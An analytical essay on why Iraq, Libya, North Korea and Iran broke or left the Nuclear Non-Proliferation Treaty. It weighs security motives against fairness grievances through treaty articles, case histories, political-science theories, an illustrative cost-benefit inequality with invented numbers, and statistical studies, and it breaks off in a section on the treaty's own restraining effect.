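# Security motives and fairness grievances in nuclear treaty violations and withdrawal

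## The treaty, the four cases and the rival explanations

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in July 1968, came into force in March 1970 and has about 190 member states. It allows five of them to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The rest have promised not to acquire them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have openly tested nuclear weapons. Israel neither confirms nor denies having them, but other governments assume it has them.

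Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran all joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and all four broke their obligations. North Korea is also the only member ever to announce its withdrawal. The usual explanation is that these governments wanted the bomb for security reasons, because they had enemies or plans for war. A rival explanation concerns the treaty's terms, which allow five members to have nuclear weapons and forbid them to all others. Governments that think a rule unfair may see less reason to keep it. Which explanation is right matters for the design of any similar rule, including proposals to limit who may hold large numbers of the specialised chips that train AI models. If the motive is fear, the rule needs security assurances and good inspection, whereas resentment calls for more equal terms.

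### What each class of member gives and gets

The official text, the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA)'s *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, uses a date to separate nuclear-weapon states from all others. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five states qualify, and no later test can qualify another. An amendment could in principle move the date, but Article VIII gives each of the five a veto over amendments.

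The other members carry most of the obligations. Under Article II they promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them. Under Article III they, unlike the five, must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Articles IV and VI set out what members get in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", so long as they respect the ban on weapons, and it commits members to exchange equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and governments have argued ever since over whether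 the five nuclear-weapon states must disarm or only negotiate. The International Court of Justice held in a 1996 advisory opinion that the duty includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion, but it set no date either.

The five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states build them. The non-nuclear members also gain from each other's promises, since each can expect its neighbours to be under the same ban and inspections. But the treaty contains no promise of protection. The five have pledged not to use nuclear weapons against members that have none, with exceptions that have varied over the years, but those pledges are not part of the treaty. A government that fears one of the five, or a state outside the treaty such as Israel, therefore gives up a possible deterrent without getting a firm limit on that enemy's arsenal.

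Article X lets any member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The member must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events. Nothing in the article lets the other members overrule its decision. A government that wants to leave lawfully has to claim a danger to its supreme interests whatever its real reasons are, so a security argument in a withdrawal letter proves little about motive by itself.

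### Violation, finding and withdrawal

Defection from the treaty can mean secret violation or withdrawal, and neither is the same thing as a formal finding of non-compliance.

A state commits a secret violation when it hides material, plants or weapons work that it has promised to declare or forgo. Which article it has broken can be unclear. Undeclared work with uranium breaches the state's safeguards agreement and so, apparently, Article III. Whether it also breaches the ban on "manufacture" in Article II depends on how early manufacture begins. William Foster, then head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that the test was an activity's purpose, and that building a prototype, or parts useful only in a weapon, would tend to show a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) recounts how the State Department relied on this testimony in 2005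 to conclude that Iran had violated Article II, a reading that some experts reject because it judges a state by its apparent intentions. The IAEA cannot easily settle such disputes because its inspectors follow nuclear material and have only limited authority to investigate design work that uses none.

Governments decide whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, through the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who reports it to the Board. If the Board finds the state in non-compliance, it reports the state to the Security Council. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, points out that member states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. He counted eight states that IAEA staff had reported to the Board for violations. The Board found six of them in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North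 Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. It did not find South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance, although *Exposing nuclear non compliance* classes both as non-compliant in effect. The number of findings is also a poor measure of how many states had bomb programmes, since Romania's offence was separating 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, under the Ceaușescu regime, which the next government reported voluntarily.

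Members have the right to withdraw from the treaty. A state that gives proper notice does not violate the treaty by leaving, but withdrawal does not undo any breaches it committed as a member.

| State | Joined | Began weapons work | Came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | Early 1980s, after some interest in the 1970s | 1991, after defeat in the Gulf War | Non-compliance finding in 1991; programme dismantled under inspection; never withdrew |
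| Libya | 1975 | 1970s, with a fresh start in the 1990s | Late 2003, by its own admission | Gave the programme up under inspection; never withdrew |
| North Korea | 1985 | By the 1980s | 1992, when inspectors found its declaration incomplete | Non-compliance finding in 1993; announced withdrawal in 1993 (suspended) and 2003; first nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran | 1970 | Secret nuclear work from the 1980s; organised weapons work until 2003 | August 2002, through an exile group | Non-compliance findings in 2005 and 2025; Israeli and US attacks in 2025 and 2026; still a member |

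The starting dates are rough because outsiders reconstruct them afterwards, and they depend on whether one counts from a leader's order, a first purchase of sensitive equipment or a first design study. The dates of joining are firmer. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) States Parties* (2009), a US Defense Department list, lists Iraq as ratifying in October 1969 and Iran in February 1970, before the treaty was in force. The two-tier structure was in the text from the beginning, so none of the four states can have discovered it after joining.

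Iraq cheated from inside the treaty and never tried to leave. Inspection practice made this easier. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, inspectors spent the first two decades mainly checking declared material at declared sites, and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere. The programme was exposed only because Iraq lost a war. In July 1991, 31 Board members voted for the finding against Iraq, three abstained, and only Iraq voted against. So most of the developing countries on the Board were willing to condemn it. Libya also cheated from inside, but its government admitted it and cooperated, and Findlay records that the Board reported the case to the Security Council only "for information purposes".

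North Korea had to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 18 months of joining the treaty, but took more than six years. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and soon found that the plutonium they analysed did not match the government's account. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, some three weeks before the IAEA Board's formal finding, and suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and maintained that its withdrawal took effect the next day, because all but one day of the three-month notice period had already passed in 1993. Most other governments wanted a new three-month period. The treaty's members have never issued a joint statement on the point, according to NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear security, but the general view is that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003.

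Iran has so far stayed in the treaty. The Board first found it in non-compliance in September 2005, for years of undeclared work with nuclear material, and again in June 2025, for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw from the treaty, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV. Lawmakers were still debating withdrawal in November, according to the headline of Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

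### Security, grievance and their competitors

A state has a security motive if it wants nuclear weapons to deter attack, protect the regime or gain military freedom of action. The motive can be defensive, as when a government fears invasion, or offensive, as when it hopes nuclear weapons will let it fight a conventional war without facing nuclear threats from the other side. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, and a remedy for the defensive motive, such as a promise not to attack, may do nothing about the offensive one. Most formal models of cheating build on this account, with the state weighing the value of the weapon against the risk of exposure.

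A fairness grievance is a complaint that the rules, or the way powerful states apply them, treat like states unequally. The strongest claim about its role is that resentment makes leaders want the bomb. A more modest claim is that leaders want it for other reasons, and that the treaty's unfairness removes a moral objection or wins them sympathy abroad, which makes the consequences of getting caught less severe. A third possibility is that leaders decide first and use the complaint only to justify their decision. These claims need different evidence, and a government's loud complaints are not enough to show which one is correct.

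The claim about sympathy has some support. *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, describes a widespread view among non-nuclear members that the major powers, above all the United States, use the treaty to discipline states they dislike, and reports that this view has produced enough support for Iran to exasperate Washington. But the damage the book describes is mainly to attempts to tighten the regime. Members resist stricter export controls or decline the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Refusing new duties is very different from building a bomb, and Miller and colleagues infer from the treaty's near-universal membership that states which joined without nuclear weapons must think that giving them up is compatible with their interests.

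Another possible explanation is that governments want the bomb for prestige, as a mark of great-power status. The treaty reinforces this idea by recognising five nuclear-weapon states. Prestige is easy to mistake for a fairness grievance because the same speech can express both, but a government seeking prestige wants to join the upper tier, while an aggrieved one objects that the tier exists. Secrecy counts somewhat against prestige as a motive, because a government gains no prestige from a programme while it is hidden.

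Domestic politics can also sustain a programme. Scientists, officers and officials acquire budgets and careers that depend on it, and a ruler may need to satisfy hard-liners or rally the public around a national achievement. Domestic politics better explains why a programme outlasts the threat that first justified it than why it began.

Another possible explanation is the leader's outlook. Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya ruled for decades with few checks, so their personal views of the world could decide nuclear policy. A leader who sees foreign powers as hostile and his own nation as their equal may feel threatened and insulted at the same time. In such a case, the distinction between security and grievance is partly a product of the analysis, and one can ask at most which of the two led him to act when he did.

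### Three complaints that often run together

The oldest complaint is that the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their arsenals for more than half a century while holding others to the ban. As Miller and colleagues note, they have not completed even intermediate steps such as a ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of bomb material. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference that made the treaty permanent in 1995, called the unequal obligations "a legitimate grievance". Members raise it at each review conference, including the one in 2026. The five reply that past reductions show good faith, and many Western specialists regard disarmament as secondary to the treaty's main purpose. Even if the complaint is justified, nearly every non-nuclear member can make it, so it is a poor explanation of why these four defected.

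The regional double standard is a narrower complaint, that other governments tolerate Israel's nuclear weapons but punish its neighbours' nuclear programmes. Israel never joined the treaty and so breaks no promise under it, whereas Iraq, Libya and Iran did promise. That answer is legally sound, but to the neighbours it can look like a reward for staying out. A harder problem is that Israel's weapons endanger its enemies as well as seeming unjust to them, so a complaint about fairness may actually express a security motive. In principle the two motives can be distinguished, because peace with Israel would ease the fear even if it kept its arsenal, but the charge of favouritism would stand until outside powers applied the same rule to everybody. North Korea lies outside the region, so its conduct needs another explanation.

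The third complaint concerns civilian technology, mainly uranium enrichment. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, and the same machines can produce low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Many Western specialists see the spread of such equipment as a flaw in the treaty that suppliers should correct by refusing to sell it, but many non-nuclear members see such refusals as taking back what Article IV gave them. Iran's version of the complaint is the best known, because the Security Council ordered it in 2006 to suspend enrichment while also acknowledging its rights under Article IV. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exile group revealed the hidden facilities in August 2002, and the IAEA Board first called for a suspension in September 2003. The demand to suspend therefore cannot have caused the earlier concealment,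 although earlier refusals by foreign suppliers might have contributed to it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

No single document settles a motive, and governments have reasons to misstate theirs. Five questions help, though none is decisive alone.

- What did leaders say in private? In public they address an audience: other developing countries, their own citizens, or the Security Council under the terms of Article X. A grievance that fills the speeches and is missing from closed meetings was probably for show. Private talk has audiences too, however, and a dictator may boast or rage in front of subordinates.

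- When did the programme speed up or stop? The division between the five and the rest has not changed since 1970, and a constant cannot by itself account for a change. Wars, attacks and new enemies can be matched to dates. So can some grievances, such as a cancelled reactor sale or an order to stop enriching, and those deserve the same check.

- Whom was the weapon meant for? Plans that name a particular enemy point to security, and their details may show whether the purpose was to deter that enemy or to attack it. A weapon with no evident target fits prestige or domestic politics better. Where the target is Israel, this question cannot separate fear from the regional double standard.

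- Which concessions changed behaviour? If a government halts work in return for a promise not to overthrow it, regime survival was at least part of the motive. If it holds out for a recognised right to enrich, the complaint about civilian technology has some weight, or else it wants to keep the means of making a bomb. Nobody has ever tested the complaint against the five in this way, because they have never offered to give up their arsenals.

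- Did equally aggrieved states also defect? Most non-nuclear members resent the slow pace of disarmament, and all but a handful have kept their side of the treaty. That weighs heavily against the idea that resentment is enough. It does not exclude a combined effect, in which grievance tips a government that already feels threatened, and to detect that one would have to compare states that faced similar dangers and differed in how unfair they thought the treaty.

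## What theory says about why states cheat or leave

Political scientists have studied why states want nuclear weapons far more than why treaty members violate the treaty. France tested a bomb in 1960, before the treaty existed, and India tested a device in 1974 without having joined, so neither violated it. A theory that explains their decisions still has to explain why Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea accepted a ban and then broke it.

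### Security, domestic politics and norms

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) compared three models of nuclear decisions. In the security model, a government builds the bomb to counter a military threat it cannot meet in another way. Strong states build their own weapons, weak ones look for a nuclear-armed ally, and each new arsenal frightens another rival into starting a programme. States join the treaty because each would rather go without the bomb than see its neighbours get it too. The disarmament promise in Article VI hardly matters on this view, since keeping or breaking it does not change a non-nuclear state's security.

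The domestic politics model focuses on groups inside the state that gain from a nuclear programme: nuclear laboratories, parts of the armed forces, and politicians who need a popular success. India is Sagan's main case. China tested a bomb in 1964, but India took ten years to respond with a test. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the decision with a few advisers and nuclear scientists, and the defence minister reportedly heard of it only ten days before the explosion. Her public support rose by about a third in the following month. Sagan admits this does not prove a domestic motive, because Gandhi never explained her decision. Article VI has some influence in this model, because supporters of a bomb in other countries gain an argument against its opponents when the nuclear powers reaffirm plans to use their weapons first or refuse to ban tests.

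In the norms model, governments acquire nuclear weapons as symbols, because they believe that a modern state or a great power has them, just as small, poor states set up national airlines. France's leaders took the first decisions towards a bomb in December 1954 and May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956 that many historians give as the cause. West Germany, Italy and several other European states faced a similar Soviet threat but did not build one. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons in 1991 and had given them all up by June 1996. Sagan argues that the treaty had by then changed what possession meant, so that keeping the weapons would have put Ukraine in the company of Iraq and North Korea rather than, as thirty years earlier, France and China. Economic pressure from the United States and its allies also mattered, so the case does not isolate the effect of norms. This model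 leaves more room for fairness than the other two, because the ban loses legitimacy if the five recognised nuclear states seem to have given up on disarmament.

Sagan challenged the security model but conceded that it best explains the largest number of cases. He did not dispute a list of such cases that included Iraq and Libya, and possibly North Korea and Iran. He objected mainly to the evidence. Leaders have an interest in saying that they acted for national security, and historians who know that a state built a bomb can nearly always find an earlier threat that "must" have caused it. Researchers looking for grievances face the same problem, since almost every government has a recent slight to complain of.

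### Ruling coalitions and leaders' identities

Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, raised a different objection to the security model. States such as South Korea and Taiwan changed their nuclear policies over some thirty years while facing much the same dangers. Outside protection did not account for the changes either. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all turned away from nuclear weapons without a superpower's guarantee, and superpower commitments failed to stop programmes in North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Israel.

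Solingen argued that governments whose supporters want foreign trade, loans and investment accept nuclear limits more readily than those backed by inward-looking, nationalist or radical religious coalitions. In Argentina and Brazil, civilian governments backed by banks and exporters abandoned their programmes, even though Argentina had lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. She also cited Pakistan's new openness to joining the treaty or a regional ban, but Pakistan tested nuclear weapons four years later. She limited her argument to undecided states and sought to explain restraint more than the wish for a bomb.

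In her theory, an inward-looking government loses less from sanctions and may gain support at home by denouncing foreign privilege. Such a government could well complain loudly about unfairness and build a bomb without the complaint having caused the programme.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans argues that a leader's decision to seek nuclear weapons depends on how that leader sees the nation. From case studies of leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India, he concluded that the few with definite nuclear ambitions were "oppositional nationalists". They saw their nation as naturally at odds with an external enemy, which made them fearful, and as naturally that enemy's equal or superior, which made them proud. In the chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, Hymans writes that a frightened leader overestimates threats, feels an urgent need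 to act, and may lump threats to the nation's status together with threats to its survival.

The claim to equal rank is different from a fairness grievance. An oppositional nationalist compares his nation with a particular adversary and would presumably want to match that adversary's power even under a treaty that treated all members alike. Hymans also describes leaders who consider their nation equal to others but do not see those others as enemies. These leaders could resent an unequal treaty without feeling that they need a bomb.

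### Threat, allies and preventive attack

More than two dozen states have had a nuclear programme with a military side, but only ten have built weapons. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) attribute the difference to a contest between the state that wants the bomb, its enemies and its allies. The state must be willing, meaning that the bomb's security benefit exceeds the cost of the programme. It must also have the opportunity, which it lacks if an enemy can credibly threaten to destroy the programme before it produces a bomb. The threat is credible when the enemy would be better off attacking than living with the new nuclear power.

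A weak state under serious threat would gain most from nuclear weapons, but it is also the easiest to attack before it can build them. A strong state can deter such an attack but has less need of the weapons. Among states without an ally, only those that are both fairly strong and gravely threatened are likely to acquire them.

An ally can remove a state's need for a bomb by guaranteeing its security. A less reliable ally may instead help the nuclear programme continue, by shielding it from attack while leaving the state afraid enough to pursue it. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* concludes from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that the protector may have to threaten to withdraw its protection as well as offering it.

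Debs and Monteiro discuss Iraq and Iran in their chapter on states facing adversaries, and North Korea in their chapter on loose allies. Libya is not among their sixteen case histories. The grouping fits the results, since North Korea is the only one of the four to have built a bomb, and Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's programme. It explains less well why a weak state would try at all. In principle, such a state could finish a weapon before its enemies found out, but Debs and Monteiro say that no state in this position has ever done so and that modern surveillance makes it very unlikely. A government that tries anyway must judge its chances of concealment differently or value the weapon more highly. It may want the weapon for offensive purposes, as captured records suggest Iraq did.

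Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman also treat arms control as a bargain between states that may attack each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they argue that monitoring thorough enough to prove a state is keeping its word may also show an enemy what to strike. A state that fears attack may therefore hide things even when it would accept the limits on its weapons. Their earlier *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty as chiefly an arrangement among the strongest states to keep nuclear weapons from others. If so, the treaty's inequality is part of its purpose, and members comply more because of inducements and threats than because they think the terms are fair.

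In both bargaining accounts, a government's opinion of the treaty's fairness does not directly affect its decision to cheat or leave. Leaving that opinion out is reasonable if threats and alliances predict behaviour well enough without it, which statistical tests can partly check.

### The argument from fairness

Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* makes the fullest case for including fairness in the explanation. She argues that an unequal treaty can be legitimate if the inequality has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis was that the five recognized nuclear powers would eventually disarm. Members accepted the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states as temporary, but have come to suspect that it is permanent. She says a regime meant to transform the nuclear world has become one for managing it in the interests of the nuclear powers.

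The inequality goes beyond who may own the weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers have their own deterrents and NATO members are protected by their allies', while other states must rely on law and morality for protection. The IAEA monitors the ban on new weapons and the Security Council can enforce it, but no institution monitors or enforces disarmament. Tannenwald adds that the nuclear powers and their supporters now want other members to give up enrichment as well, although at least eighteen countries already enrich uranium.

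Favouritism makes fairness grievances worse. In 2005 the United States agreed to open nuclear trade with India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group of exporting states later waived its own rules to allow it. Pakistan was refused the same exception and blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material. In one statement, its delegate called the waiver discriminatory and said it harmed Pakistan's security, so Pakistan's conduct is poor evidence for either fairness or security as the sole motive.

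Conservative critics call complaints of unfairness a cynical excuse for building weapons. Tannenwald replies that states not seeking weapons regularly complain too. In April 2013, Egypt's delegation walked out of a treaty meeting in anger because a promised conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons had not taken place. South Korea, a close US ally, thought it deeply unfair that Washington let Japan, but not South Korea, reprocess spent fuel. These examples are imperfect because Solingen counts both countries among states that had earlier tinkered with a weapons programme, but neither was known to be seeking a bomb when it complained.

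This is good evidence that the grievance is sincere, because governments without bomb programmes would have little use for it as a cover. But it also weakens the claim that grievance causes defection, since these governments resent the treaty and still comply with it. Egypt's sincerity is also not evidence that leaders in Iran or North Korea are sincere. Showing that grievance causes defection would require an example of a government that would have kept its promise under fairer terms, and Tannenwald does not offer one.

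Tannenwald's evidence bears more directly on cooperation. Non-nuclear members that support the treaty have resisted wider inspections, stricter rules on withdrawal, and proposals for multinational control of fuel production. The United States has also struggled to make them care about violations by Iran and North Korea. She thinks they object to the new duties as unfair rather than ineffective, and she quotes a Brazilian delegate who warned against widening the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear members. But Brazil enriches uranium, so it also has a material interest in opposing limits on enrichment. Tannenwald accepts that security and economic interests may explain part of the resistance.

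### Whether disarmament would help

If unfairness weakens the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, disarmament by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states should strengthen it. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, collected the arguments for and against this "linkage hypothesis" and grouped them into five categories: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for non-proliferation.

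Knopf's policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes direct and indirect links between disarmament and proliferation. The link is direct if the nuclear powers' own conduct leads another state to seek the bomb. It is indirect if their failure to disarm makes other states less willing to enforce the ban, which lowers the barriers for a state that wants a bomb for any reason. Knopf considers fairness the most powerful reason to expect a link, because people react strongly when someone breaks a bargain with them and may refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would serve their interests. But he expects disarmament to have a modest effect, and notes that cuts could unsettle allies who rely on American protection.

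Knopf argues that some link probably exists because the case against one does not hold everywhere. But exceptions to that case only make a link possible. His example of a direct link is India, whose elites often cite China's arsenal as a reason for their own. The motive in that example is fear, which Chinese disarmament might have eased even if no Indian had ever thought the treaty unfair.

In the speech *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”* (2013), Christopher Ford, who then worked for the US Senate's Appropriations Committee, denied that disarmament had brought any such benefit. He granted that a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots sacrifices some fairness. But he argued that while the United States cut its nuclear force by more than three-quarters after the Cold War, India and Pakistan became nuclear-armed rivals, North Korea built a bomb and Iran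 pushed ahead with its nuclear program. He attributed the tighter sanctions on Iran and North Korea to their secret plants, missile launches and nuclear tests, not to American disarmament. He also saw no change in developing countries' positions after four years of President Obama's pro-disarmament policy. The Non-Aligned Movement, the main grouping of developing states, had recently endorsed Iran's reading of the treaty.

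Knopf replies that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the five recognized nuclear powers intend to give them up, such as ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests. This is a fair response to the figures on stockpiles, but it is less convincing for the Obama years, when Washington did signal its intentions, though the Senate never ratified the test ban. If every disappointing result can be explained by saying the signal was too weak, no evidence could count against the hypothesis. Ford's comparison over time does not prove his case either, as he acknowledged, because proliferation might have been worse without the cuts.

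Ford and Tannenwald, who are on opposite sides of this debate, both attribute the consensus at the treaty's 2010 review conference largely to an agreement on the Middle East, where Arab states wanted action on Israel's weapons. The regional double standard, at least, could therefore decide whether a conference succeeded. When the agreement came to nothing, Egypt left a meeting but remained in the treaty.

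### Leaving as a protest

Pretorius and Sauer (2022), in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, argue that aggrieved members could go further and leave. They borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that dissatisfied members of an organisation can either complain or quit, and they think complaint has failed. Non-nuclear states have already acted outside the NPT. In 2017, 122 of them voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. Pretorius and Sauer argue that by also remaining in the NPT, these states help its five recognised nuclear powers to present their arsenals as lawful.

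Pretorius and Sauer defend a collective exit. They argue that if a large group of states with clean inspection records left together because the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers had not disarmed, the stigma would fall on those powers. The departing states could stay under the newer ban treaty and transfer their inspection agreements to it. Critics answer that the departing states would be throwing away the only legal promise of disarmament the five have made, and that some might then build weapons. Pretorius and Sauer expect few to do so, and would blame the treaty's lost legitimacy for any that did, though this would do little to reassure those states' neighbours. Under the security model, a collective exit faces a further obstacle because each member has reason to want its neighbours to stay bound.

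This argument is about when leaving would be justified, not why any state has left. Pretorius and Sauer themselves find little official support for withdrawal. North Korea did complain of American nuclear threats and bias at the IAEA, but it withdrew alone and then built nuclear weapons after assuring the Security Council that it would not. Pretorius and Sauer note that most observers regard its withdrawal as self-interested.

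Their proposal suggests that a government protesting inequality would leave openly, preferably with others, and keep accepting inspections. Secret violation makes no sense as a protest because it works only while nobody notices.

### A worked decision with invented numbers

Grievance can still contribute to a decision that has other main causes. To see how much, suppose that a government cheats when

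security gain + grievance > programme cost + (chance of detection × penalty).

The left side is what the government expects to gain from cheating, including any satisfaction in defying an unfair rule. The right side is what it expects to lose. The numbers that follow are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose the programme costs 20, the chance of detection is one half and the penalty is 100. The right side is then 20 + (0.5 × 100) = 70, so a government cheats only if it expects to gain more than 70.

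| Invented case | Security gain | Own grievance | Left side | Threshold | Cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and aggrieved | 10 | 10 | 20 | 70 | No |
| Threatened, no grievance | 64 | 0 | 64 | 70 | No |
| Threatened and aggrieved | 64 | 10 | 74 | 70 | Yes |
| Gravely threatened, no grievance | 90 | 0 | 90 | 70 | Yes |
| Threatened, no grievance, others refuse to punish | 64 | 0 | 64 | 60 | Yes |

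The safe state would cheat only if its grievance were more than 60, six times its actual level. The gravely threatened state cheats no matter how fair it thinks the treaty is. A grievance of 10 changes the outcome only for a state whose security gain is between 60 and 70, so grievance directly changes few states' decisions unless many are near the threshold. The result is the same if grievance is not a motive but only removes a scruple about breaking a promise, one that would otherwise have counted 10 against cheating.

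The last row shows the indirect route. Suppose that 60 of the 100 points of penalty come from a possible attack by an enemy and 40 from sanctions that need other countries' help. If aggrieved states refuse to join in and the sanctions lose half their force, the penalty falls to 80, the expected penalty to 40 and the threshold to 60. A state with a security gain of 64 now cheats even though it has no grievance of its own. Resistance to tougher inspections can have the same effect. If the chance of detection drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and the penalty stays at 100, the threshold is again 60. Both changes together lower it to 52. The indirect route therefore affects more states than the direct one, because it lowers the threshold for every state that might cheat.

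This argument has limits too. Other countries' reluctance to punish does little to stop an enemy that is ready to attack alone. If a credible threat of attack raised the penalty to 200, the threshold would be 120 and even the gravely threatened state would hold back. Debs and Monteiro explain many abandoned programmes this way. Countries may also be reluctant to punish for reasons other than resentment, such as trade or rivalry with Washington. Bell et al. (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, attribute the declining effectiveness of American non-proliferation policy to a less favourable balance of power, polarisation at home and weaker normative foundations.

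The inequality also treats fear and grievance as separate quantities, and Hymans doubts that leaders calculate this way. The inequality is mainly useful as a guide to where to look. The indirect effect on inspection has better support so far than the other indirect effect, since most of the developing countries on the IAEA's Board voted to condemn Iraq in 1991.

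## What comparisons across many countries show

If threats and alliances drive nuclear decisions, as the bargaining theories assume, states with dangerous rivals and no strong ally should start weapons programmes more often than other states. Political scientists have tested this by coding data on nearly every country for every year since 1945 and looking for traits associated with weapons programmes. Very few have tried to include resentment of the treaty. Their results are therefore much more informative about security motives than about resentment, and evidence that security motives matter does not show that resentment is irrelevant.

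### Rivalries, disputes and alliances

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. Using data from 1945 to 2000, they fitted hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state takes a step in a given year if it has not already done so. States with long-running rivals or frequent military disputes were more likely to move towards a bomb, and states with a great power's security guarantee were less likely to. Economic development also mattered. Countries with weak ties to the world economy were more likely to seek a bomb, which fits Solingen's argument about inward-looking governments.

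Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, studied the decision to start a nuclear weapons programme separately from the possession of finished weapons. Security concerns helped explain both. Technical capacity helped explain which states started programmes, while economic capacity and domestic politics helped explain which states possessed weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, although Jo and Gartzke did not think the treaty had stopped proliferation worldwide.

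Models of this kind estimate how much a trait multiplies a state's risk, but the risk being multiplied is tiny. Suppose one counts Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria as the members that have run serious weapons programmes in breach of the treaty. (Some lists add Romania or Yugoslavia.) Members have together spent roughly 8,500 years in the treaty since 1970, so these five cases amount to about one programme per 1,700 member-years. If a bitter rivalry tripled a member's risk, to use an invented figure, its chance of starting a programme would still be only about one in 570 a year. A security threat can therefore raise the risk a great deal even though nearly all threatened members comply.

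### How well the findings predict

In a 2016 article, the political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 of the variables in this literature and found that none consistently explained or predicted proliferation. His models predicted little better than an extremely simple one. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) describes his three methods. He checked whether each variable's effect held up alongside many combinations of the others. He fitted models to some of the cases and tested their predictions on the rest. He also used random forests, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data into groups and can detect combined effects that ordinary regressions miss.

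This is partly because members so rarely start a programme. A prediction that no member ever would is right in more than 99.9 per cent of member-years, so a model that includes rivalries and alliances has very little room to improve on it. Researchers have also proposed more explanations than there are cases to test them on.

Solingen and Malnight accept most of Bell's criticism and agree that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect. Threats influence decisions only through what leaders believe about them, and a count of past disputes does not record beliefs. Measures of trade have a similar flaw. President Park Chung-hee turned South Korea towards the world economy in 1964, when the country still traded very little, so a trade figure for that year misrepresents his policy. Solingen has a stake in this argument because the 31 variables did not include the strength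 of outward-looking coalitions, which is central to Solingen's theory. But the point about measurement is sound, and it applies even more to resentment, which is harder to observe than danger.

Their other complaint matters more for the question of fairness. Most of the models add up the effects of separate variables, but a grievance may matter only in combination with a threat. A model can test for that with an interaction term, which lets the effect of one variable depend on the level of another. But with five defectors, or even ten, the estimate would be too uncertain to be very useful.

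Many of the programmes in these data sets, including those of the five recognised nuclear powers, also began before there was a treaty to violate. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow fitted models to successive periods, tested each one on other periods, and found that the factors that predicted proliferation had changed over time. A result based on pooling France in the 1950s with Iran in the 1990s may therefore describe neither of them well. In *Predicting Proliferation* (2016), Kaplow and Gartzke had earlier criticised quantitative work for concentrating on explaining past programmes and neglecting prediction.

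### Whether the treaty itself restrains

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) seek nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but this may only be because governments with no interest in a bomb were the ones willing to sign. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, reviews studies with varying results and examines whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all. States were not assigned to the treaty at random, and nobody can observe what India would have done as a member or Sweden as a non-member.

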